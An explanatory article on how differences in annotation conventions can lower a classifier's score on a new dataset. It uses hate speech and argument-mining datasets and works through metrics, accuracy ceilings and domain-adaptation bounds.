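# Annotation conventions and cross-dataset evaluation: telling a difference in labels from a failure of the model

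## What a labelling convention is, and why a low score on a new dataset is ambiguous

An annotation convention is the set of rules, written or habitual, that people follow when they label the items in a dataset. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, usually learns its categories from examples that people have already labelled. If researchers then test it on a dataset whose annotators followed different rules, it will usually score lower. The score alone doesn't show whether the model made mistakes or only applied the rules it had learned, and often the drop comes from both.

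The annotation guideline is the written part of a convention. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, describe the usual procedure. A project team defines the labels, often with examples for borderline cases, and trains the annotators, sometimes revising the definitions after a pilot round. The annotators then label at least some of the same items independently, so the team can measure how often they agree. The team settles disagreements by majority vote or discussion, and the resulting labels serve as the "ground truth" for both training and testing.

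Take a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers ordinary posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, permits this where the speaker's intention is clear. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisements forbid slurs "in any context", including contexts that are fine in a post. Now suppose that two teams build hate speech datasets, one following each rule. The same sentence gets the label "hateful" in one dataset and "harmless" in the other, and neither team has made a mistake. (Research guidelines split on this point too: Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, count a tweet as offensive if it "uses a sexist or racial slur", while Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, told annotators that no single word settles the matter.)

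Now suppose a classifier is trained on the stricter dataset (the source dataset) and tested on the more lenient one (the target dataset). It flags the quoting post, which is scored as an error. But the output is right by the source convention, so this is a convention mismatch, where the two conventions give the same item different labels. A genuine model failure is an output that is wrong by the convention the model was trained to follow. The same output would have been a genuine failure if the source annotators had exempted condemnations.

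Such failures do happen. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected replies that people had written to rebut hateful statements and asked several models whether the replies were hateful. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, wrongly flagged about 9% of them. Across this task and a similar one with replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies that it had separately mistaken for sincere uses of the harmful language, compared with 5% of those it had recognised as mentions. This suggests that the errors came from trouble telling use from mention rather than from a different labelling rule, particularly since the prompt defined the categories. The toxicity score from Perspective, an off-the-shelf tool in the same comparison, had a 20% false alarm rate, which is harder to interpret. The tool scores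 toxicity rather than hate speech, and a reply that repeats an ugly phrase might well count as toxic by the rules it learned.

### Why researchers test on a second dataset

Developers normally hold back part of a dataset during training and score the classifier on that part. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) calls this internal validation, as distinct from external validation, which checks whether performance carries over to another population or setting. Internal validation cannot reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. Geiger and colleagues describe a classifier that supposedly told criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The photographs of criminals were mugshots and the others came from professional networking profiles, so, as two critics argued, the model had learned to detect smiles. It would still have scored well on held-back photographs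 from the same dataset, because they differed in the same way.

A cross-dataset test, which scores a classifier on a dataset other than the one it learned from, is meant to catch such problems. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews the early results for hate speech. In one study, two neural networks lost more than 30 points of F1 (a score defined below, here on a scale of 0 to 100) when they were tested on a different Twitter dataset. Another study fine-tuned BERT, then a standard language model, and found losses of between 2 and 30 points across four datasets. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that researchers had badly overestimated how well their models generalise. They also write that differing annotation criteria produce "essentially different tasks". Both claims can be true, but the difference in tasks weakens the evidence for poor generalisation, because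 a model can score badly on a different task and still do well on the one it was trained for.

*Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment about coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Researcher A decides that only noun phrases can corefer and has a dataset annotated accordingly. Researcher B allows verb phrases as well. We can predict, before running any test, that a model trained on A's data will miss every verb phrase in B's. Porada and colleagues distinguish the construct (what a dataset is supposed to measure) from its operationalisation (how the annotators measured it). Two datasets can differ in either, even when both are labelled "coreference".

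### What can lower the score

A difference in convention is one of several possible causes:

- The inputs are unfamiliar. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons. People agree on which cartoon shows a cat, and the classifier may still get it wrong.
- Positives (hateful posts, say) make up a different share of the data. Several common scores move with that share even if the classifier errs at exactly the same rates.
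- The annotators followed a different convention, as with the quoted slur.
- Some labels are plain errors, wrong by the dataset's own rules. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet asking why nobody boycotts the "racist 'redskins'" coded as hate speech, although it argues against racism. They suspect that the coders skimmed it.
- Some items are ambiguous under any rule, or come with too little context for the rule to settle them. Waseem and Hovy coded a tweet calling contestants on a cooking show "just horrible" as sexist; their outside annotator did not.
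- The classifier learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that goes with the label in the source data but not elsewhere. In a Twitter dataset that goes back to Waseem and Hovy's work, Yin and Zubiaga report, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appeared in both the training and the test portion. A classifier could do well there by recognising two people's style.

A model can fail on a new dataset because the inputs are unfamiliar or because it relies on shortcuts. Label errors, ambiguous items and a different share of positives can also lower the score, even when the model is no worse and the labelling rules are the same. Ruling out a model failure therefore doesn't show that the labelling conventions differ.

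Labelling errors and differences in convention are easy to confuse, because both can make a classifier's output disagree with the labels. Evidence from object detection, the task of locating objects in images, suggests one way of telling them apart. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares detectors trained on the original labels of street-scene datasets with detectors trained on new labels for the same datasets. It reports that detectors generally did best on the style of annotation they had trained on, which is what a difference in convention would produce. For some detectors and datasets, though, training on the new labels also improved the score on the old ones. A change of convention alone should not have that effect. The more likely explanation is that the old labels contained mistakes, such as missed objects, and that cleaner training data improved the score under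 either set of labels.

### Covariate shift, shift in class frequencies and concept shift

Statisticians describe such differences with probabilities. Let x be an input, such as the text of a post, and y its label. Then p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y) is the share of each label, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. The full distribution of a dataset, p(x, y), equals p(y|x) times p(x), and any part of it can change between source and target. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the field's terms in disarray and proposed definitions that many later papers adopt:

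- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift, or a shift in class frequencies: p(y) changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same.

A shift in class frequencies leaves p(x|y) fixed but generally changes p(y|x). Suppose a kind of borderline post is four times as common among hateful posts as among harmless ones. If half of all posts are hateful, such a post is hateful with probability 0.8. If one post in ten is hateful, the probability falls to about 0.31, even though the labelling rules are the same. The frequencies make no difference when the input completely determines the label.

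A convention mismatch is one form of concept shift, a change in p(y|x), but concept shift has other causes. p(y|x) can also change because careless annotators mislabelled a certain kind of post, or because one team's annotators saw the whole conversation and the other's saw a single message, so that x leaves out something that affected the label. Finding concept shift therefore doesn't establish why the labels differ.

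Real datasets also often don't fit these definitions neatly. Two hate speech collections typically differ in both their search terms and their guidelines, so p(x) and p(y|x) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that combination aside because they considered it rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) apply "concept shift" more loosely, to chest X-rays from different institutions, where the images may differ too. This looser sense, which covers any change in the relation between input and label, is the useful one for cross-dataset tests.

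Unlabelled data is not enough to determine which shift has occurred. The textbook chapter gives the example of a target dataset with exactly the same pictures as the source, but with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped. The pictures alone would not reveal the change. To identify it, one has to look at the labels and how people chose them.

### What the scores measure

For a classifier with two labels, most scores are calculated from four counts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through a test set of 1,000 items, treated here as posts. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 hateful posts (true positives) and misses 20 (false negatives). It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless posts (false positives) and passes 810 (true negatives).

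Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the label, here 890 out of 1,000, or 0.89. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled hateful, here 80 out of 170, or 0.47. Recall is the share of posts labelled hateful that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 90 + 20), or 0.59. A useless classifier can still have high accuracy. One that never flags anything would score 0.90 on this test set.

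Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.89. The dataset labels 10% of posts as hateful, and the classifier flags 17%. Two labellers choosing independently at those rates would both choose "hateful" in 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017 of cases and both choose "harmless" in 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.747, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.764. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.126 / 0.236, or 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

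These numbers depend on the test set as well as the classifier. In the table below, the classifier always flags 80% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones, and only the mix of posts changes.

| Score | 500 hateful posts in 1,000 | 100 hateful posts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

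F1 drops by 25 points on a 100-point scale while accuracy goes up, even though the model and the labelling rules are unchanged. A change in class frequencies alone could in principle cause a cross-dataset loss of that size, which is a reason to report the share of positives next to any F1 score.

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag items whose score exceeds a threshold. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores rank the items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Neither a badly placed threshold nor a change in the proportion of positives alone affects it. A convention mismatch can still lower AUC, for example when the classifier ranks quoted slurs near the top and the target annotators label them harmless.

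Another limit of kappa and F1 is that they measure how far two sets of labels agree, not which set is right. Swapping the two labellers turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, but leaves both scores unchanged.

### Why the cause matters

Each kind of shift has a different remedy. For covariate shift, the textbook chapter's remedy is to retrain with more weight on the source examples that resemble the target data, which requires target inputs but no target labels. For a shift in class frequencies, the weights come from the ratio of label shares, which one can estimate from the classifier's own predictions if it is reasonably accurate. For a sharp concept shift, the chapter suggests little beyond collecting new labels and training from scratch. Reweighting would not help because the reweighted examples would still have the old labels.

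More source data or a stronger model will not repair a difference in rules either, and can make the score worse. Suppose again that the source annotators counted quoted slurs as hateful and the target annotators did not. A weak classifier misses some of the posts that quote slurs, and so matches the target label by accident. A better one applies the source rule more consistently and flags more of those posts, each of which counts as an error against the target labels. The next section derives how far a difference in labels limits the score of even a perfect classifier. The opposite misdiagnosis is also harmful, because a team that blames the guidelines when the model is failing to recognise quotation will leave the model as it is, and the model will go on removing posts by people who object to hate speech.

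Cohen and colleagues advise against training on the target dataset's labels for chest X-rays. They suspect that a model tuned to a hospital's own labels mostly learns local bias, which may not match what is in the images. They would rather treat each prediction as defined by its training data, so that a model predicts "NIH Pneumonia" (after the US National Institutes of Health dataset) rather than pneumonia as such. Their objection is stronger in medicine, where a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the annotators wrote, than for a platform's content rules, where the classifier has to reproduce the company's decision about quoted slurs.

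## How a difference in labels caps the score

A classifier that applies the source convention without a single mistake will still lose points on the target dataset wherever the target annotators followed a different rule. The score it gets there is the ceiling. For accuracy, the ceiling takes only a few lines to derive, and the derivation assumes only that each convention gives every item one definite label. (Annotators who share a rule still disagree with each other, and the section on agreement takes up whether that sets a limit of its own.)

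### The identity for two labels

Suppose every item in the target dataset has two labels, the one the target annotators gave it and the one the source annotators would have given it. An item is agreed if the two labels match and disputed if they differ. Let a be the share of agreed items. A classifier that always outputs the source label is right on every agreed item and wrong on every disputed one, so its target accuracy is a.

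A real model also makes mistakes by its own convention. Let e1 be the share of all target items that are agreed and that the model gets wrong. Let e2 be the share of all target items that are disputed and on which the model departs from the source label. With only two labels, a model that departs from the source label on a disputed item must land on the target label, which counts as correct. So

accuracy = a − e1 + e2

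Both e1 and e2 consist of model failures, but only e1 lowers the score. In the previous section's example, the quoted slurs that a weak classifier misses belong to e2.

Even when a is known, accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the model learned the source convention. With a = 0.86 and a measured accuracy of 0.84, the model could be right by the source convention on 98% of the items (e1 = 0.02, e2 = 0) or on only 74% (e1 = 0.14, e2 = 0.12). Telling these cases apart requires source labels for a sample of target items, which the fifth step covers.

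With more than two labels, a model that departs from the source label on a disputed item may output a third label that is wrong under both conventions. The identity still holds if e2 counts only the disputed items on which the model outputs the target label. Outputting a third label leaves accuracy unchanged, since the source label would also have been wrong. Such errors can be common. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of hate speech classifiers, reports that a model called Laya labelled 46% of offensive posts as hate and 32% as normal. If "offensive" were the source label for those posts and "hate" the target label, only the 46% labelled as hate would count as correct.

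### A worked example

Consider 1,000 target posts, sorted by the label each convention gives them:

| | Hateful under the target rule | Harmless under the target rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Hateful under the source rule** | 180 | 20 |
| **Harmless under the source rule** | 120 | 680 |

The perfect source classifier flags 200 posts, and 300 are hateful by the target labels. Its scores are:

- Accuracy: (180 + 680) / 1,000 = 0.86
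- Precision: 180 / 200 = 0.90
- Recall: 180 / 300 = 0.60
- F1: 2 × 180 / (200 + 300) = 0.72
- Cohen's kappa: chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.63

The same outputs would score 1.00 on all five against the source labels. The F1 of 0.72 falls short of that entirely because the labels differ, although such a score would normally suggest a mediocre classifier.

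A model that sticks to the source label on every disputed item cannot beat any of these numbers, because its mistakes on agreed items only add false positives or remove true positives. But a model that departs from the source label on disputed items can exceed the F1 ceiling while its accuracy stays below the accuracy ceiling. For example, a model might flag all 320 posts that are hateful under either rule, plus 130 of the 680 that are harmless under both. It would be wrong on 250 posts by its own convention, a quarter of the total. Its target accuracy would be 0.85, just below the ceiling, but its F1 would be 2 × 300 / (450 + 300) = 0.80, well above the 0.72 of the perfect source classifier, and its kappa would be 0.69. So an F1 above the ceiling is not evidence that a model learned its convention well.

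### When one rule covers part of the other

The arithmetic is simpler when the conventions are nested. Suppose everything the source annotators call hateful is also hateful under the target rule, but the target rule covers more. Let r be the share of target positives that the source rule covers. The perfect source classifier has no false positives, so its precision is 1 and its recall is r, which gives

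F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

The formula also applies when the source rule is broader, as with the quoted slurs in the previous section. Recall is then 1, and precision, the share of source positives that are also target positives, replaces r.

| Share r of target positives covered by the source rule | F1 | Accuracy, if 10% of items are target positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
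| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

F1 depends only on r here, while accuracy also depends on how rare positives are. A source rule that misses half of what the target annotators call hateful lowers F1 by 33 points but accuracy by only 5. A perfect source classifier would lose 30 points of F1, the size of the larger losses that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed, if the source rule covered about 54% of target positives. That would be a large but conceivable difference between two definitions of hate speech.

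The same reasoning can show that a mismatch is too small to explain a loss. *To Jev or Not?* trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on a hate speech dataset called MHS. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones, was at least 0.80 on its own dataset and 0.273 on HateCheck, a suite of test cases. At accuracy A, macro-F1 cannot fall below A / (1 + A), so the accuracy on HateCheck was at most 0.38. A perfect source classifier would score that low only if the two conventions disagreed on at least 62% of the test cases, while labels assigned by coin toss would disagree on about half. If the conventions agreed on 80%, e1 would have to be at least 0.42. Most of the loss is probably model failure.

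### When a new threshold repairs the loss

Part of a loss may disappear once someone moves the classifier's threshold. This depends on where the disputed items stand in the classifier's ranking.

The 120 posts that are hateful only under the target rule might be mild insults, which the classifier ranks just below the 200 posts it flags. Lowering the threshold until it flags 320 posts then catches all 300 target positives with 20 false alarms. Or the 120 posts might be something the source annotators never associated with hate, such as politely worded conspiracy theories about an ethnic group, and be scattered at random among the 680 harmless posts in the ranking. Each further post the classifier flags then has only a 15% chance of being a target positive, so lowering the threshold reduces F1.

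| | The 120 rank just below the flagged posts | The 120 lie scattered among the harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the source threshold | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.79 |

(The table assumes that posts within each group are in random order.) In either case, changing the threshold can't fix the errors on the 20 posts that are hateful only under the source rule. If they are quoted slurs, the model scores them as high as sincere ones, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them would also exclude much of the real hate speech.

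Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the general condition that the probability of a positive label under the source convention is a strictly increasing function of the probability under the target convention. The two conventions then rank all items in the same order, and the best target classifier is the source score with a new threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) illustrates this with a smoker and a non-smoker. If the smoker is more likely to have a disease in the source population, the same must hold in the target population, though the probabilities themselves may change.

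Scott also shows that a change in class frequencies satisfies the condition, so a loss that disappears with a new threshold does not prove that the conventions differ. One can sometimes choose the threshold without target labels. If moderators have time to review 5% of posts, one can set the threshold to flag 5%, and under Scott's condition no other way of choosing that many posts would include more target positives. Finding the threshold with the best accuracy or F1 requires target labels or further assumptions.

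The condition is hard to meet. If the source annotators label every mild insult harmless, those labels don't teach the classifier to score a mild insult above a post with no insult. It can learn the order below the cut-off only if annotators label borderline posts inconsistently or mild insults resemble severe ones. The condition also fails when the conventions differ over a particular kind of item, such as quoted slurs. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) models this case by letting the gap between source and target probabilities depend on the item's features, so a quoted slur and an unquoted insult could get different corrections.

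Thresholds can matter a good deal. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared the published thresholds for several hate speech detectors with the thresholds that gave the best F1. The best threshold was much lower than the published one for BERT-HateXplain and much higher for text-Moderation.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) and *xList-Hate* (2026) avoid the problem by reporting AUC, the latter on the grounds that a small amount of data is enough to refit the threshold. AUC is a good choice for comparing models, but in diagnosis it can hide a mismatch. In the left-hand column of the table, AUC is 0.98 although the classifier misses 40% of target positives at its original threshold. Scott mentions that, for one type of annotator noise that preserves the ranking, the classifier with the best AUC on the noisy labels also has the best AUC on the clean ones. It is safer to report AUC together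 with F1 at the original threshold. A high AUC with a low F1 points to a different cut-off or different class frequencies, while a low AUC means that the ranking doesn't fit the target labels.

### What the theory of domain adaptation proves

Domain adaptation is the problem of training on one dataset for use on another, and its best-known theorems limit how large the target error can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the following bound for any classifier h in a given class (a term for sampling error is left out here):

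ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target, each measured against that dataset's own labels. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ. Two classifiers in the class may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

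To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate changes by at most ½ d between target and source inputs. On the source, it is at most the error rate of h plus that of h*. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

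When the inputs are the same, λ reflects a mismatch between conventions. Suppose the source dataset contained the same 1,000 posts, labeled under the source convention. Every classifier is wrong under exactly one of the two conventions on each of the 140 disputed posts, so λ is at least 0.14. It equals 0.14 if the class includes the source rule.

When the source and target inputs differ, λ can be 0 even when the labelling rules conflict. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on the number line. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are labelled 1 only above −1/2. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are labelled 1 only below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every input correctly, so λ is 0. But the source rule labels every target input 1 and is wrong about half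 of them, so the ceiling for a model that follows it is 0.5. The joint error doesn't reflect this because one classifier can follow the source rule in one region and the target rule in the other.

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the distance between the labelling functions, f_S and f_T, which play the part of the two conventions:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d′(S, T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

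The term d′ is a similar measure of the difference in inputs. The proof needs a class of functions that contains both f_S and f_T. The last term is the share of items that the two conventions label differently, measured on the source inputs or the target inputs, whichever gives the smaller share. On the target inputs, this share is 1 − a.

Ben-David and colleagues had stated a bound with the same last term, but focused on the difference in inputs because they expected the difference in labelling "to be small in practice". One of their examples is a spam filter, where they assume that users mostly agree about what spam is. That assumption is much less safe for hate speech datasets with different guidelines.

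Both theorems limit the error from above, so neither proves that a ceiling exists. Take a model that is wrong by the source convention on 10% of the 1,000 posts. With identical inputs, Zhao and colleagues' bound puts its target error at 0.24 or less. That leaves room for a target error of zero, so the bound alone cannot show that a mismatch costs anything. The identity, rewritten for errors, gives

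target error = (1 − a) + e1 − e2

This model's target error lies between 0.04, if all its departures from the source labels are on disputed posts, and 0.24, if they are all on agreed posts. A perfect source classifier has a target error of exactly 0.14.

Zhao and colleagues do prove a lower limit on error for methods that transform the inputs until source and target look alike. In their number-line example, such a transformation can make the two datasets coincide, after which any classifier's source and target errors sum to 1. Their general theorem uses only the difference in class frequencies. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the theorem to more than two classes and note that it holds however much data there is. But the limit is a weak measure of mismatch. In the worked example,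 20% of posts are hateful under the source rule and 30% under the target rule. For a classifier with no source error, the theorem implies only that the target error is at least 0.5%. The actual error is 14%, because the two rules label far more posts differently than the class totals indicate.

Critics often complain that one cannot calculate these bounds. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that estimating the last term usually requires some target labels, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues call decompositions that rely on unknown labelling functions "not very informative". This is a serious problem for a developer who has no target labels, but someone evaluating a finished classifier already has them and can estimate *a* by asking people to apply the source rules to a sample of target items.

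### Which models the ceiling binds

The ceiling applies to a model that has no information about the target convention, and more source data does not raise it. As the model gets better at the source convention, e1 and e2 both shrink towards zero and accuracy approaches a, from above if e2 was larger than e1. A bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) has the same structure, in that a larger source sample reduces the term for sampling error but does not change the term for the difference in labelling.

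Unlabelled target data does not reliably help either, as the swapped cat and dog labels showed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result about learners that see labelled source items and unlabelled target items. Even if the source and target share a labelling rule and have similar inputs, these learners are not guaranteed to succeed unless some classifier in the learner's class also has a low error on both. When the inputs are similar but the labelling conventions differ greatly, no classifier can have a low error on both.

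A model exceeds the ceiling for accuracy only if e2 is larger than e1, that is, if more than half of its departures from the source label fall on disputed items. In the worked example, only 14% of posts are disputed. A model that departed from the source label on 100 random posts would gain about 14 correct answers and lose about 86, so its accuracy would fall from 0.86 to about 0.79.

Trained classifiers, though, tend to err on borderline posts rather than at random. Conventions also tend to differ on those posts, so a model that flags slightly too many could exceed the ceiling by luck. A large margin is less likely to be luck and suggests that the model had some information about the target convention, or that the estimate of a is wrong, perhaps because the source annotators did not follow their written guideline.

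A model can get such information from target items that leaked into its training data, from fine-tuning on a few target labels, or, if it is a language model, from the target's definition in its prompt. *To Jev or Not?* tests the effect of the definition by running models on identical texts with and without it. Even without a definition, a general-purpose language model may have no single source convention from which to calculate a, because it learned from text by people with many different ideas of what counts as hateful.

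## First step: compare who labelled the data, by what rules and for what purpose

Before running any test, an evaluator can read how the two teams labelled their data and list the items that their conventions should lead them to label differently. This is the easiest part of the diagnosis, but the evaluator has to write the list before seeing the model's errors. Someone who has already seen the errors can nearly always find a difference in the guidelines to blame for them.

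### The procedure

Start by collecting each dataset's guideline, the instructions that annotators saw on screen, and the rule for combining their votes. Then make a table that records, for each dataset:

- Scope: which groups, topics or kinds of content the label covers.
- Edge cases: how to label quotations, irony, or slurs that members of a group use among themselves.
- Unit of annotation: whether annotators judged a sentence, a post or a conversation, and how much context they saw.
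- Default: which label an item gets when annotators are unsure or split.

Labelling whole discussions instead of single comments can substantially change the share of positive labels. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, had three experts check 248 comments from 39 Reddit discussions for inappropriate language aimed at a person or group. On average, the experts marked 54% of the comments as containing it. If a discussion counts as positive when it contains at least one such comment, the average rises to 90% of discussions.

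The rule for resolving disagreement between annotators matters most for borderline items. Suppose three annotators each independently have a 40% chance of calling a post hateful. The post gets the label "hateful" 35% of the time under majority vote, but 78% of the time if one vote is enough. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 48 take a simple majority, 27 bring in additional annotators, and nine discard items on which annotators disagreed.

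For each difference in the table, we write down the kind of item it affects, the label under each convention, and the error a perfect source classifier would therefore make. We then estimate how common such items are, for example by searching the target dataset for them. When one rule covers only part of what the other covers, the formula for nested conventions turns that estimate into a ceiling for F1. If only 2% of the target positives fall outside the source rule, the difference is real but can't explain a large loss in F1.

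### Hate speech guidelines side by side

The table below compares six English hate speech datasets. The first four rows follow a comparison by Yin and Zubiaga, and the last two follow *To Jev or Not?*. Founta (named after its first author) and HatEval are collections of tweets. Dynamic contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, and MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

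| Dataset | Who can be a target | What counts as hateful | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | A minority | Attacks, negative stereotypes, any sexist or racial slur, defending xenophobia or sexism | An ambiguous tweet on such a topic counts if the user's screen name is offensive |
| Davidson | Any group or its members | Expressing hatred, humiliating, insulting | No single word settles the matter |
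| Founta | A person or group, because of race, religion, disability and the like | Expressing hatred, humiliating, insulting | None given |
| HatEval | Women or immigrants | Spreading or justifying hatred or violence, dehumanising, intimidating | Hate against anyone else does not count |
| Dynamic | Marginalised groups, but not men, white people or heterosexuals as such | Derogation, animosity, dehumanisation, threats, support for hateful entities | Reporting or rejecting hate does not count |
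| MHS | Anyone, because of an innate characteristic | Hostile or malicious language driven by prejudice | None given |

These entries are enough to make some predictions:

| Trained on | Tested on | Items likely to be disputed | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | Davidson | Abuse of gay or disabled people | Missed |
| Dynamic | MHS | "White men are trash" | Missed |
| Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Song lyrics that contain a slur | False alarm |
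| Waseem and Hovy | Dynamic | Posts that repeat a slur to condemn it | False alarm |

Swapping source and target should reverse the direction of each error.

The example about white men comes from *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024), which breaks down the definitions of six datasets into nine aspects, such as whether dominant groups can be targets and whether stereotypes count. It marks each aspect as included, excluded or unmentioned, and sets no expectation for the unmentioned ones. That rule is a good one to copy, though it leaves many gaps, since 24 of the 54 entries are marked unmentioned, including seven of the nine for the HateXplain dataset.

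Evaluators also change the convention when they convert labels. HateXplain has three labels, "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", and most cross-dataset tests need two. *To Jev or Not?* counts offensive posts as non-hate, while *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts them as hate. The test set in *To Jev or Not?* has 594 hateful, 548 offensive and 782 normal posts, so 31% are positive under the first conversion and 59% under the second. A classifier that matched the first conversion perfectly would have an F1 of 0.68 under the second.

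The conversion in *Self-Train, Then Buy* has an even larger effect. It counts a tweet from Davidson's dataset as hate if most annotators chose "hate", or if most chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate". The second group makes up 69.8% of the resulting positives. A classifier that reproduced Davidson's majority labels without error would find only the other 30% and score an F1 of 0.46. The comparison should therefore include both the annotation guideline and the code that prepares the labels.

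### What six datasets call a claim

Terms that sound technical can raise the same problem as contested ones like hate speech. Argument mining looks for the parts of an argument in text, and the central part is the claim. For *What is the Essence of a Claim?* (2017), Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues took six existing English datasets with annotated claims, and one of the researchers read 50 claims from each to see what the annotators had marked.

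In the microtexts, which are short arguments of at most five parts, about half the claims are about what "should" happen. The claims in the student essays rely on phrases that essay-writing textbooks recommend. Annotators labelled comments from the blogging site LiveJournal and from Wikipedia talk pages by the same loose rule, which defines a claim as a subjective statement that prompts the question "why are you telling me that?" and needs a justification. In practice, the LiveJournal claims include single words, expressions of regret and chat with no argument.

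The datasets also differ in the unit of text that was labelled. Some annotators marked clauses, and they disagreed about whether a connective such as "therefore" belongs to the claim. To make the datasets comparable, Daxenberger and colleagues counted a sentence as a claim if any word in it was labelled as part of a claim.

They then trained several classifiers on each dataset. For the scores within a dataset, they used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has been the test set. Across datasets, they trained on all of one and tested on all of another. Because claims are rare in most of the datasets, they randomly discarded non-claims from the training data until the two classes were about equal in size. They did this 20 times and combined the predictions of the 20 resulting models by vote. The table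 gives macro-F1 for their best system across datasets, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) with features for words, grammar and sentence structure.

| Dataset | Sentences with a claim | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microtexts | 25% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Student essays | 30% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Blogs and user comments | 5% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
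| Various genres (editorials, court summaries) | 20% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| LiveJournal comments | 8% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 12% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

On average the classifier's score fell from 0.65 to 0.56. Random guessing scores about 0.50, so the classifier lost more than half of its margin over chance. Daxenberger and colleagues conclude that transfer suffers because the datasets differ in what counts as a claim. Their reading of the datasets makes this plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of genre, since nobody labelled the same sentences under two datasets' rules.

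The LiveJournal and Wikipedia datasets come closest to a control, because the same researchers annotated both under one rule. Training on LiveJournal and testing on Wikipedia lowered the score by only 2 points, and the reverse lowered it by 4. But scores on both datasets were low to begin with. Training on the mixed-genre dataset also gave slightly better results on LiveJournal than training on Wikipedia did, despite the mixed-genre dataset's different rule, so sharing a rule seems to help less than one might expect.

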